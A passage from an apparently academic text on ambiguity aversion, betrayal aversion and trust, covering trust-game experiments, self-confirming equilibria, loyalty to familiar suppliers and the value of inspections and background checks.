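Bets on what the partner will do give a cleaner measure. In *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2018), 182 people in Rotterdam played the same game in euros, but the partner had a third option, which was to take €18 and leave the truster €10. After deciding whether to trust, each person chose repeatedly between a bet that paid €15 if the partner took a given action and a known chance of winning €15. These choices gave a matching probability, the known chance that the person found as attractive as the bet, for each action and each pair of actions.

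The method relies on the fact that, whatever a person believes, the probabilities of three exclusive actions average one third and those of the three pairs average two thirds. Matching probabilities that depart from these averages therefore reveal an attitude toward ambiguity. Write $\bar m_1$ for the average matching probability of the single actions and $\bar m_2$ for that of the pairs:

$$\text{aversion}=1-\bar m_1-\bar m_2,\qquad \text{insensitivity}=1-3(\bar m_2-\bar m_1)$$

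Insensitivity means distinguishing too little between different likelihoods. In the table, three people all believe the partner will be trustworthy with probability 0.2, take the middle option with probability 0.3 and be selfish with probability 0.5. The averse person marks every bet down by 0.1, and the insensitive person moves every probability halfway to 0.5.

| Bet on the partner being | Neutral | Averse | Insensitive |
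|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Selfish | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Trustworthy or middling | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Trustworthy or selfish | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Middling or selfish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **Aversion** | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Insensitivity** | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The underlying belief can then be worked out. For an action with matching probability $m_i$, where $m_{jk}$ is the matching probability of the other two actions together, it is

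$$p_i=\frac12+\frac{m_i-m_{jk}}{2(1-\text{insensitivity})}$$

For "trustworthy", this gives 0.2 in all three columns.

In the experiment, 54 percent of people trusted, while only 22 percent of partners chose the fully trustworthy option. The median person's aversion to ambiguity was zero, so ambiguity aversion cannot explain the typical person's caution. But it did help explain who trusted, since a one-standard-deviation increase in aversion lowered the predicted chance of trusting by 8 percentage points. Beliefs mattered more. For someone with no insensitivity, a one-standard-deviation increase in optimism about the partner raised the predicted chance by 26 points. People also expected others to act as they did themselves, and those who were selfish as partners expected selfishness.

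Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about beliefs using a different method in *Decomposing Trust*. They compared a trust game with versions that each removed one or more possible causes of distrust, and found that beliefs were a key driver. Risk attitudes, feelings about how the money was divided and betrayal aversion mattered only among people who were optimistic enough about their partners, since someone who expects to be cheated already has enough reason to refuse.

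### Cards, snacks and partners

The trust experiment does not show whether people feel differently about ambiguity that comes from a person. In their later study, Li and colleagues had three groups, 248 students in all, place the same kinds of bets. The first group bet on how an unseen card was marked, the second on which of three snacks another student would choose, and the third on that student's choice in the trust game. The snack bets involved social ambiguity but no possibility of betrayal.

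| What the student bet on | Average aversion | Average insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The marking on a card | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice of snack | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice in the trust game | −0.05 | 0.28 |

Students showed significant ambiguity aversion only toward the cards. They were less averse to ambiguity about people, and the possibility of betrayal did not significantly change that aversion. Li and colleagues suggest that people mind ambiguity less when they feel competent to judge its source, and a student has some idea of what another student will do but no idea how an experimenter marked a card.

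They conclude that there was no betrayal aversion, and that apparent differences between trusting people and trusting chance may come from social ambiguity. The bets don't fully support this conclusion. A student could bet that the partner would be selfish and win €15 if that happened. Even a student who lost a bet on trustworthiness had not entrusted anything to the partner. The bets therefore measure how people feel about not knowing whether a partner will be selfish, and someone might be calm about that but still hate being betrayed.

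The results don't explain the earlier cross-country gap very well either. If people dislike social ambiguity less than ambiguity about chance, they should demand less from partners than from a lottery, but Bohnet and colleagues found the reverse. Differences in beliefs or in insensitivity could still explain the gap. Eighty of the people in the 2018 trust experiment came from the third group in the table, so the two studies are not independent evidence about trust.

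### Hiding who did it

Years earlier, *What you don't know won't hurt you* (Aimone and Houser, 2012) had held the source of ambiguity fixed and varied only whether trusters would find out that their own partner had betrayed them. A truster could split $10 evenly with a partner or let the partner divide $30, either by giving each of them $15 or by keeping $28 and leaving the truster $2. In one version, the partner's decision set the truster's pay. In another, a computer drew the truster's result at random from the decisions of all the partners in the session. The chance of a bad result was the same and still depended on human choices, but a truster who got $2 this way did not learn whether their own partner was to blame.

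Of the trusters who would find out their partner's decision, 65.4 percent trusted, compared with 92.0 percent of those who would not. Neither beliefs about partners nor ambiguity about human behavior easily explains the difference, because the pool of decisions was the same for both groups. But when Aimone and Houser reran the experiment and also gave the instructions about the computer to trusters who would find out, 85 percent of them trusted, not significantly less than 92 percent. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the instructions.

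In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011), the share of partners who betrayed rose from 66.3 to 85.3 percent when they knew that trusters would not learn who had betrayed them, and trust fell to 58.8 percent. Trusting then earned $3.91 on average, less than the guaranteed $5 from not trusting, so caution was sensible even for people who did not mind betrayal.

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, combined the two lines of work. Their trusters faced either a human partner or a machine that copied human choices with the same probabilities. The type of partner did not change trusters' beliefs or attitudes to ambiguity, but they trusted humans less than the machine, even after the researchers controlled for those beliefs and attitudes. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger toward human partners. Attitudes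 to ambiguity influenced trust as well, so neither explanation rules out the other.

This is the best evidence that betrayal aversion is separate from ambiguity aversion, although the statistical controls should be treated with some caution. Engelmann and colleagues point out that measures from separate tasks contain errors, and that a regression using them can attribute the effect of one cause to another. The finding that the machine did not change beliefs or ambiguity attitudes is stronger evidence because it does not depend on such a regression.

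Aversion to ambiguity and aversion to betrayal have different consequences for contracts and monitoring. A truster who dislikes ambiguity should welcome reliable figures on how often partners cheat, but one who dislikes betrayal may know the exact figures and still refuse to trust, or may prefer an arrangement that hides who was responsible for a loss.

### When odds blur together

The trust game made people less sensitive to likelihood than the card and snack bets did, but no more averse to ambiguity. Li and colleagues think people find ambiguity about a strategic choice harder to process. Someone who can't tell a 30 percent chance from a 60 percent chance treats both as closer to even odds than they are.

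Aversion lowers the value of every bet, whereas insensitivity lowers the value of likely successes and raises that of unlikely ones. In the earlier example, the partner is worth 10 if they cooperate and 0 if they don't, and the outside option is worth 4. A neutral player who thinks the chance of cooperation is 0.35 values the partner at 3.5 and stays away. The insensitive person from the table treats 0.35 as 0.425, values the partner at 4.25 and trusts. If both thought the chance was 0.9, the neutral player would value the partner at 9 and the insensitive person at 7, so only the neutral player would trust if the outside option were worth 8.

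In Li and colleagues' trust experiment, the 26-point effect of more optimistic beliefs shrank to 22 points for a person of median insensitivity, and to 15 for someone more insensitive than three quarters of the others. More insensitive people still had expectations about their partner, but acted on them less. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, likewise found that people often neglect their expectations when deciding whether to trust, and that expectations matter more when something brings them to mind. Information about the odds also affected trust more when it was precise than when it was ambiguous.

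An insensitive player would also value safeguards differently than a neutral one would. A restriction that raised the chance of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.7 would add 2 to the partner's value for the neutral player but only 1 for the insensitive one. A restriction that raised the chance from 0.9 to certainty would add 1 for the neutral player and 3 for the insensitive one, assuming they recognize that cooperation is certain. Insensitivity may therefore lead someone with no general dislike of ambiguity to strongly demand complete guarantees.

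### Pessimism that depends on the game

In the trust game, one player's outcome depends on what the other decides. In many other games both players move at once, and the same low valuation may mean either that a player expects the worst or that they dislike depending on someone else. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) devised a way to distinguish these two explanations in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*. Strategic uncertainty here means not knowing what another player will deliberately do.

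In the experiment, 228 people in Berlin played a stag hunt and a market-entry game. In both games, one action paid €25 or €5 and the second paid €20 or €15, depending on what the other player chose. Each action paid its higher amount in the stag hunt if both players chose it, and in the entry game if the other player chose the opposite action. Participants estimated how many of ten others would choose each action. They also named the smallest sum they would accept instead of playing the action they had chosen, and then did the same for the action they had rejected.

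For comparison, they priced lotteries with the same payoffs and known probabilities, and others whose unknown probabilities the researchers had generated from Berlin weather data. The known lotteries reveal a person's attitude to risk. If the same person prices a game differently from a lottery with the probability they stated for it, risk aversion cannot be the reason. Bruttel and colleagues describe the difference with two numbers:

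$$W=(\pi+\omega)\,u(x_{\text{high}})+(1-\pi-\omega)\,u(x_{\text{low}})-\kappa$$

Here $W$ is the value of the chosen action, $\pi$ is the stated probability of its higher payoff, $\omega$ is optimism (or pessimism if negative), and $\kappa$ is a general dislike of the source of uncertainty. Separating $\omega$ from $\kappa$ takes two prices, one for each action. In these games, any move by the other player that gives one action its higher payoff gives the other action its lower payoff. A pessimist therefore undervalues the chosen action and overvalues the rejected one, while someone who dislikes depending on others undervalues both.

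Suppose a player in the stag hunt thinks the other will choose the risky action with probability 0.7, and utility equals payoff:

| Attitude | Value of the risky action | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19 | 16.5 |
| Pessimist, $\omega=-0.1$ | 17 | 17 |
| Dislikes depending on others, $\kappa=1$ | 18 | 15.5 |

Bruttel and colleagues found no general dislike of strategic uncertainty in either game. The median participant was slightly pessimistic in the stag hunt, with $\omega$ at −0.065, and clearly optimistic in the entry game, at 0.214. These figures are based on 125 people and exclude many who answered inconsistently, for example by asking less for the action they preferred than for the one they had rejected. The signs are the same in the larger sample.

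Earlier experiments disagree about whether people generally dislike strategic uncertainty. In one by Greiner (2016), cited by Bruttel and colleagues, people paid a high price to avoid depending on partners they expected to act favorably. In another, by Ivanov (2011), 32 percent of subjects liked strategic uncertainty and 22 percent disliked it. Kelsey and le Roux (2018) report in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making* that ambiguity has a bigger effect in games than in urn problems, and that its effects when actions are complements are the opposite of those when they are substitutes. Li and colleagues warn that experiments which vary ambiguity by changing the opponent, say from a local to a foreign one, may also change subjects' beliefs.

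The Berlin results are hard to reconcile with models that give each player a fixed degree of pessimism. Those models predict that a pessimistic person will be more willing to repair a levee shared with a neighbor when unsure what the neighbor will do. But if people are as optimistic in that situation as in the entry game, each neighbor may count on the other to do the work.

### How well ambiguity models fit

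Dembo and colleagues also measure how closely each model fits people's choices between assets, where no other player is involved. They score a model by how much of the budget a subject would have had to waste for the model to explain all their choices. A score of 0.9 means that up to 10 percent was wasted. Expected utility with equal probabilities scored about 0.9 or higher for 28.6 percent of subjects. The share rises to 50.0 percent if each subject is matched with the better-fitting of two alternatives: a model that weights the best and worst cases, and one that keeps fixed probabilities but relaxes expected utility.

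No single model fit best at every threshold. The best-and-worst-case model scored above 0.8 for 83.1 percent of subjects, compared with 76.6 percent for the fixed-probability alternative, but it scored above 0.9 for 39.6 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for the alternative. Unknown probabilities did not make people less consistent in general, since expected utility fit their choices about as well as it fit choices in a matching experiment with known probabilities. Ambiguity models added more explanatory power when probabilities were unknown, but the gains were modest. The better-fitting one reduced the apparent waste by more than 2.5 percent of the budget for over half the subjects, and by more than 5 percent for over a quarter.

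## Why an ambiguity-averse player stays with familiar partners

The prediction that players stay with familiar partners is based on the idea that experience gives them evidence about what those partners will do. A theorem by Battigalli and colleagues also relies on evidence from experience, but it concerns familiar strategies rather than familiar partners, so it supports the prediction only with further assumptions.

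### What repeated play reveals

In their model, a large population fills each role in a game. Each player faces a new, randomly chosen opponent every round and afterwards sees their own payoff, though often little else. If people's habits don't change, a player who sticks to one strategy for long enough learns how often it yields each payoff.

A self-confirming equilibrium is a steady pattern of play in which every strategy people keep using is best for them, given some belief that fits everything they see while using it. Players' beliefs about each other must be correct in a Nash equilibrium, but here they can be wrong about anything that a player's own choices prevent them from seeing. Someone who never lends to strangers may wrongly believe that strangers seldom repay, and never find out. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but many self-confirming equilibria are not Nash.

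Let $s^*$ be the strategy a player has long used and $s$ one they have never tried. The player has learned the expected payoff of $s^*$, written $U(s^*)$, so no ambiguity about it remains and their attitude to ambiguity can't affect its value. But several accounts of how opponents behave may fit what the player has seen, and these can imply quite different payoffs for $s$. Under the smooth rule, a more averse player with the same beliefs values $s$ less. With values converted back into payoffs, the argument fits on one line:

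$$V_{\text{more averse}}(s^*)=V_{\text{less averse}}(s^*)=U(s^*)\;\ge\;V_{\text{less averse}}(s)\;\ge\;V_{\text{more averse}}(s)$$

If the less averse player has no reason to leave $s^*$, the more averse player has none either. So every self-confirming equilibrium among less averse players is also one among more averse players, who may have others. The set of equilibria is largest when players follow the maxmin rule and consider every account that fits their evidence. This result shows which habits can last, but not how likely a population is to fall into any of them.

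### Two games of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, the player who wants to match can enter a low-stakes game, which pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, or a high-stakes game, which pays 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. The player can also take an outside option that pays slightly more than 1, say 1.1.

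Once people settle into either game, opponents choose heads half the time, because players would exploit any other frequency. The low-stakes game is therefore worth 1.5 and the high-stakes game 2. A player who doesn't mind ambiguity ends up in the high-stakes game, because it seems worth at least 2 even before they try it. Whatever probability they give to an opponent choosing heads, they will think that either heads or tails has at least a 50 percent chance of matching.

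An ambiguity-averse player can reason differently. Suppose they think that either all opponents in the high-stakes game choose heads or all choose tails, and that the two are equally likely. Choosing heads then pays 4 every time or 0 every time, and so does choosing tails. No other belief makes an untried game look worse. If the player uses the smooth rule with $\varphi(x)=-e^{-\alpha x}$, where a higher $\alpha$ now means more ambiguity aversion, the high-stakes game is worth

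$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+e^{-4\alpha}}{2}\right)$$

The table gives the lowest value that each game can have for someone who has never played it.

| Aversion $\alpha$ | Low-stakes game, untried | High-stakes game, untried | Where a player can stay for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | high-stakes game |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 1.80 | high-stakes game |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.13 | either game |
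| 10 | 1.07 | 0.07 | either game or the outside option |
| Maxmin | 1.00 | 0.00 | either game or the outside option |

Once $\alpha$ passes about 0.26, the untried high-stakes game can look worse to low-stakes players than the 1.5 they know they are getting. They may then stay in the low-stakes game forever, losing 0.5 a round, even after playing thousands of rounds of a very similar game. Only a far more averse player, with $\alpha$ above about 6.9, can remain in the outside option, losing 0.9 a round and never learning anything about either game.

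The trap depends on what players can see and do. If everyone could observe how opponents behave in the games they don't enter, they would learn the value of every strategy, and only Nash equilibria would remain. If players couldn't see even their own payoffs, experience would give a familiar strategy no advantage, and a maxmin player would always choose the outside option. A player who could commit to choosing heads or tails by a coin flip would expect 2 from the high-stakes game however opponents behaved. Battigalli and colleagues show more generally that binding randomization removes the effect of ambiguity aversion, provided players see their payoffs. They leave it out of the main model because an ambiguity-averse player who sees the coin land may no longer want to follow the result.

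### Thinking of more possibilities

A player can also get trapped by noticing more ambiguity, without disliking it more. Pozzi (2025), in *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, compares players who make the same average prediction but differ in how many possibilities they take seriously. His example has one game of matching pennies, which pays 3 or 0, and an outside option slightly above 1. Take three players who all use the square root for $\varphi$ and all expect heads half the time on average:

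| What the player believes about opponents | Value of the game |
|---|---|
| They certainly split evenly | 1.50 |
| Half a chance that they split evenly, a quarter each that all choose heads or all choose tails | 1.09 |
| Half a chance that all choose heads, half that all choose tails | 0.75 |

If the outside option pays 1.1, only the first player enters. The others stay out and never discover that the game is worth 1.5. Pozzi proves that spreading beliefs out in this way, without changing their average, preserves every self-confirming equilibrium and may add more. The result requires that players be at least slightly averse to ambiguity and that the wider beliefs still fit their evidence. He concludes that players who ignore ambiguity may earn more than players who think it through.

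He also lets players be unsure of one another's private characteristics, and applies the theory to hiring. A worker decides whether to apply for a job and, if so, whether to work hard. The firm decides whether to invest in the worker, and can buy insurance against shirking. The worker's payoff comes first:

| | Firm does not invest | Firm invests | Firm invests and insures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker applies and works hard | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, −1 |
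| Worker applies and shirks | 3, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 2 |

A worker who doesn't apply gets 1. Without ambiguity aversion, workers always apply, since they must expect at least 1.5 from either effort or shirking. Firms always invest, with or without insurance, for a similar reason. Workers then learn that effort is worthwhile, firms learn that workers make an effort, and firms drop the insurance. But a maxmin worker who has never applied sees that both effort and shirking could yield 0, and so doesn't apply. If all workers do this, the market shuts down, and nobody learns how firms would have treated them.

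### From familiar strategies to familiar partners

Pozzi's workers meet a different firm each time they apply, so they can become used to applying but not to an employer. Likewise, the low-stakes player above faces a stranger in every round. To explain loyalty to a partner, we have to treat "deal with A" and "deal with B" as two strategies. In the earlier example, A is worth 5 and B is worth anything from 3 to 8, so a maxmin player stays with A. The theorem allows this, but applying it to partners requires several more assumptions.

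This explanation assumes that each partner's behavior is steady and that the player ignores any effect of today's choice on what the partner does tomorrow. Battigalli and colleagues note that their results cover a fixed group of players only if the players ignore such effects. That is a strong assumption for a partnership, because many partners behave well in order to keep the other's business.

Dealing with A must also reveal little about B. If B has published references, or if A and B are very similar, the player can narrow B's range without dealing with B.

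For the player to stay with A, even trying B must look unattractive. A player with a hundred rounds ahead could play ten with B and go back to A if they went badly. Under the smooth rule, a mildly averse player might well do this, since B could turn out to be worth 3 more per round than A. A maxmin player who plans ahead wouldn't, because in the worst case B cooperates with probability 0.3, and then every plan that includes B earns less than staying with A throughout. Battigalli and colleagues conjectured that ambiguity-averse players stop experimenting sooner than others, and Pozzi cites later work on learning in support.

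Even with all this in place, loyalty wouldn't be good evidence of ambiguity aversion. In matching pennies, no single probability could keep a player out of the high-stakes game, because a lower chance of winning with heads meant a higher chance of winning with tails. But trusting B is profitable only if B cooperates, and the player can't bet that B won't. A pessimist who is sure that B cooperates with probability 0.3 will therefore also stay with A forever, and so will never find out that they are wrong.

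### Experiments with unfamiliar opponents

Experimenters have mostly varied how foreign or socially distant the other player is. Kelsey and le Roux recruited 181 students in Exeter and Delhi and expected them to play more cautiously against foreigners. Sixty students played people at their own university, 61 Exeter students played Indian opponents, and another 60 Exeter students chose an action against each kind of opponent.

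All of them played two games of strategic complements and two of strategic substitutes. In one of the complements games, the row player could take a sure 115 or choose an action that paid nothing if the opponent made one particular choice and 135 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of row players who chose the safe action. The figures for the group that faced both opponents follow from the test statistics that Kelsey and le Roux report.

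| Game | Faced only locals | Faced only foreigners | Faced both: against the local | Faced both: against the foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements 1 | 63 | 83 | 67 | 63 |
| Complements 2 | 73 | 87 | 67 | 50 |
| Substitutes 1 | 50 | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| Substitutes 2 | 67 | 67 | 60 | 67 |

In the complements games, students who faced only foreigners played safe more often than those who faced only locals, which looks like ambiguity aversion. But students who faced both played safe less often against the foreigner. In the substitutes games, the column players showed the opposite pattern. Those who faced only foreigners played safe less often than those who faced only locals (71 and 65 percent, compared with 80 and 77), while those who faced both played safe more often against the foreigner (77 and 60 percent, compared with 70 and 50). These reversals look like noise, since each group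 had only about 30 people in each role and the differences between groups were not significant over the whole experiment.

The comparison itself also has problems. The Exeter students knew that their Indian opponents had already made their choices and that those opponents' payoffs were fixed. Kelsey and le Roux point out that students may have played differently against foreigners simply because they couldn't affect the foreigners' payoffs. Students who faced both kinds of opponent may also have wanted to look consistent, and the researchers overheard some worrying that they would seem racist if they treated the two differently.

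The same students also bet on an urn like Ellsberg's. When all the bets paid 100, 73 percent chose the ball with the known one-third chance. When that bet paid 95 and the others still paid 100, 74 percent chose one of the ambiguous balls, so most of them would not give up 5 percent of a prize to avoid ambiguity. Those who played safe in the games were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the known ball. Kelsey and le Roux conclude from this contrast that ambiguity matters more in games than with urns. However, the safe action in the game above removed all risk as well as all ambiguity, while every bet on the urn was a gamble, so ordinary risk aversion could account for much of the difference.

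None of these students could choose whom to play. Kelsey and le Roux suggest letting people pick their opponent and seeing whether they would pay to avoid the foreign one, which would be a much better test of loyalty. The closest experiment so far is Pulford and Colman's, in which people preferred a co-player whose odds they knew, but they learned those odds from a description rather than from past dealings.

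A player may not see an unfamiliar opponent as ambiguous if a stereotype seems to predict what the opponent will do. In *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, Laban-Peryman and Kelsey (2021) had British and East Asian students at Exeter play a stag hunt and a bargaining game against someone of their own or the other culture, which they could tell from the opponent's appearance. The researchers expected players to make safer choices against someone from the other culture, but players seemed to rely on stereotypes instead, especially in the bargaining game. The British players acted as though East Asians would be more cautious than other British people, and this stereotype proved misleading. If nobody tests a wrong prediction like this, it can last as long as ambiguity.

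People might also fear betrayal more from unfamiliar partners. Polipciuc (2022), in *Group identity and betrayal*, tested this with first-year students whom their university had randomly assigned to groups of about 60 that took classes and socialized together. She ran a trust game a month after the groups formed and another seven months later. As in Bohnet and colleagues' study, trusters named the smallest share of trustworthy partners at which they would trust. Other students also named a minimum share, but for them a computer would draw the result from partners' actual decisions, so that beliefs about partners were the same in both versions.

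| Smallest acceptable share (percent) | Partner decides, own group | Partner decides, other group | Computer draws, own group | Computer draws, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one month | 62 | 61 | 50 | 55 |
| Seven months later | 55 | 60 | 61 | 62 |

People demanded somewhat more from partners than from the computer in the first experiment, but not in the second. Betrayal aversion did not depend on the partner's group in either. In the second experiment, some students trusted their own group more in the first of their two decisions, which Polipciuc attributes to beliefs about trustworthiness and concern for the other person's payoff. The samples were small, with 65 trusters in the first experiment, after she excluded those who had misunderstood the instructions, and 93 in the second. The students also never learned which member of a group they were playing, so the experiment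 tests closeness to a group, such as classmates, better than familiarity with a partner who has a track record.

### Why firms keep their suppliers

Businesses show loyalty to partners they know. Interviewers for *Courts and Relational Contracts* (Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff, 2002) asked private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine what they would do if a firm they had never bought from offered an input for 10 percent less than their current supplier. Across 1,115 supplier relationships, managers said they would refuse the offer in 15.5 percent of cases, buy from both firms in 34.4 percent, and switch to the new firm in 50.1 percent.

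Ambiguity about the new supplier might explain the refusals, but so might more ordinary causes. Switching is expensive when a supplier has to tailor the input to the buyer, and Johnson and colleagues found that buyers were more reluctant to switch when inputs were complex. An existing supplier also risks losing future orders if it delivers shoddy goods. A buyer who expects better behavior from it may be right, and would then have a reason to stay even without disliking ambiguity.

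Managers who thought the courts could enforce contracts were also more willing to try the new supplier, including when the goods were custom-made. In customer relationships up to two months old, firms that trusted the courts let customers pay 16.6 percentage points more of the bill after delivery than other firms did. In relationships older than a year, the difference was only 4.5 points and not statistically significant. Courts seem to help firms deal with strangers, while firms that know each other rely on the relationship.

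An ambiguity-averse player would do this, but so would others. Suppose a court can recover 5 for the player whenever a partner fails to cooperate. Trusting A is then worth 7.5, and trusting B is worth 6.5 in the worst case. The maxmin player would now switch to B for any discount above 1, compared with above 2 without the court. The calculation is the same for someone who is sure that B cooperates with probability 0.3. Beliefs about the courts were also not randomly assigned. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that managers with a trusting nature may be more likely to say the courts work, and such managers may also be quicker to try a new supplier.

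Information from third parties also had an effect. Members of trade associations were more willing to switch, and firms gave about 15 percentage points more credit to customers they had first heard about through business or social contacts. A reference can narrow the range of possibilities, but it can also raise a firm's estimate of how reliable the newcomer is. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, the survey would have needed questions about how reliable managers expected the new supplier to be and how sure they were of that estimate.

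The managers who would buy from both firms are the hardest for the theory to explain. In the matching-pennies example, a player has to give up a round of the familiar game to learn anything about the other one. But a manufacturer can keep the old supplier and place a small order with the newcomer, which limits the cost of learning about it.

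## When ambiguity makes monitoring worth paying for

Ambiguity affects the value of three kinds of monitoring differently. An inspection, such as opening a crate before paying for it, shows the player what the partner has done before the player commits. A background check, such as asking a seller's other customers how reliable the seller has been, shows how likely the partner is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time. An audit, such as testing the goods after paying, comes after the player has committed, and is useful mainly because the player can then recover a loss or punish the partner, for example by suing.

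### Inspections

In the trust example, a partner is worth 10 if it cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, and the outside option is worth 4. Let $L$ be the lowest probability of cooperation that the player thinks possible. A player who can inspect first trusts the partner only if it has cooperated, and otherwise takes the 4. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $10p+4(1-p)=4+6p$, so a maxmin player values the opportunity at $4+6L$. Without the inspection they get 4 or $10L$, whichever is higher. The most they would pay to inspect is therefore

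$$4+6L-\max(4,\,10L)=\begin{cases}4(1-L) & \text{if } L\ge 0.4\\[2pt] 6L & \text{if } L<0.4\end{cases}$$

When $L$ is above 0.4, the player would trust the partner even without an inspection, so inspecting saves them 4 each time the partner defects. A lower $L$ means more defections in the worst case, which makes the inspection more valuable. When $L$ is below 0.4, the player would stay away without an inspection, so inspecting helps only if the partner cooperated, in which case the player gains 6. A lower $L$ makes this rarer in the worst case. The inspection's value therefore peaks at 2.4, when $L$ is 0.4, and falls to zero as $L$ does, because the inspection becomes less likely to change the player's decision to stay away.

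The table shows what happens as the range of possible probabilities widens around the midpoint of 0.55.

| Probability of cooperation | Value without inspection | Value with free inspection | Most the player would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.55 | 5.5 (trusts) | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 4 (indifferent) | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 4 (stays out) | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 4 (stays out) | 4.6 | 0.6 |

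More ambiguity therefore leads to more inspection only while the player is still willing to deal with the partner uninspected. The player is no longer willing to do so with partner B, whose range is 0.3 to 0.8, and would pay 1.8 to inspect B but 2.0 to inspect partner A, who is known to cooperate half the time. If the midpoint of the range is already below 0.4, extra ambiguity only reduces what the player will pay for inspection.

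A pessimist who is sure that the partner cooperates with probability $L$ would pay the same amounts, so paying a high price for inspections isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion. The calculation also assumes that the partner behaves the same way with or without an inspection. But a seller who knows that buyers open the crate has a reason to fill it properly. If an inspection turned a partner who might never cooperate into one who always did, it would be worth 6 rather than nothing.

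### Background checks

Suppose a background check would reveal B's exact probability of cooperating, $p$. A maxmin player would pay nothing for it, though they would lose nothing by accepting it for free. Once they know $p$, they get 4 or $10p$, whichever is higher. The lowest this can be is the higher of 4 and $10L$, which they can guarantee without the check. If $L$ is at least 0.4, the check can't change their decision, because every probability it might reveal is high enough for trust. If $L$ is lower, the check might reveal that B cooperates 80 percent of the time, which would raise the player's payoff from 4 to 8, but in the worst case it only confirms that they were right to stay out.

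The smooth rule gives a different answer, because good news about B also counts. Snow (2010), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, proved under a version of this rule that information that resolves ambiguity is worth more when there is more ambiguity and when the person is more averse to it. This seems to support the prediction that ambiguity-averse players monitor more, but the result depends on what the player would do without the information.

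To see this, suppose again that B cooperates with probability 0.3 or 0.8 and the player gives the two probabilities equal weight. The middle column of the table shows the most the player would pay for the check if they can always take the outside option. In the last column, they can take that option only if they buy the check, and must otherwise deal with B.

| How the player treats B's range | Free to walk away | Stuck with B unless they buy the check |
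|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=\sqrt{x}$ | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=-1/x$ | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=-1/x^2$ | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=-1/x^3$ | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Smooth, $\varphi(x)=-1/x^{10}$ | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Maxmin | 0 | 1.00 |

A player who can't avoid B will pay more for monitoring if they dislike ambiguity more, as in Snow's result. If the player can walk away, the price they will pay rises with their dislike of ambiguity only until they would rather avoid B, and then falls to zero. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities*, also find that more ambiguity-averse people pay more, but they assume that someone who doesn't buy the information has to take the ambiguous bet. This assumption is reasonable for a firm with a sole supplier, but a firm deciding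 whether to take on a new supplier can say no.

A doctor who knows that a patient is ill but not how often the treatment fails faces the same problem. The doctor can treat, test first or leave the patient untreated, just as someone can trust a partner, check the partner or take the outside option. In *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022), a more ambiguity-averse doctor needs less suspicion that the treatment will fail to switch from treating to testing, and also less to switch from testing to not treating. The range of suspicions that leads to testing therefore moves down, and may become wider or narrower.

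The same happens with B if the check costs 0.5. A player who doesn't mind ambiguity buys it if they think the chance that B is the unreliable type is between 50 and 87.5 percent. For a player who dislikes ambiguity, with $\varphi(x)=-1/x^2$, the range is about 7 to 70 percent. Disliking ambiguity would therefore make a fairly trusting player check more often and a suspicious one check less.

### Aversion to the result itself

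So far the player has disliked ambiguity about B equally with and without the check, but some theorists assume otherwise. Attanasi and Montesano treat the unknown content of the report as ordinary risk and apply ambiguity aversion only to a person who declines the report, which makes information look more attractive. *Take-up for genetic tests and ambiguity* (Hoy, Peter and Richter, 2014) does the reverse. In its model, a person who stays untested is content with an average probability of illness, but one who considers a test dislikes not knowing whether the result will be good or bad.

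Here is how these assumptions change the value of a free check on B, with $\varphi(x)=-1/x$ wherever the player is averse:

| What the player is averse to | Value without the check | Value with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Ambiguity about B, checked or not | 4.36 | 5.33 |
| Ambiguity about B, only if unchecked | 4.36 | 6.00 |
| Uncertainty about the result of the check | 5.50 | 5.33 |

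Only the player in the last row refuses the check. It would let them avoid the unreliable type, but they dislike waiting for the result more than they value that benefit. Hoy and colleagues prove that such a person always turns down a free test that could not change any decision, and may turn down a useful one.

They offer this as an explanation for the low take-up of genetic tests. When clinics in several cities offered free, anonymous tests for Huntington's disease, only 9 to 20 percent of people at risk asked for one. But a genetic test reveals something permanent about the person who takes it, so a bad result is harder to live with than a bad reference for a supplier. Hoy and colleagues themselves think people regard such tests as special. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests* also notes that experiments on ambiguity aversion concern unknown probabilities of final outcomes, not uncertainty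 about the result of a test. The second row of the table therefore seems the best starting point for partners, and under its assumption a free check is never unwelcome.

### When news widens the range

A background check can only narrow the range of probabilities, but other information can widen it, an effect theorists call dilation. In the urn example, learning that the ball was not yellow widened the range of probabilities for red.

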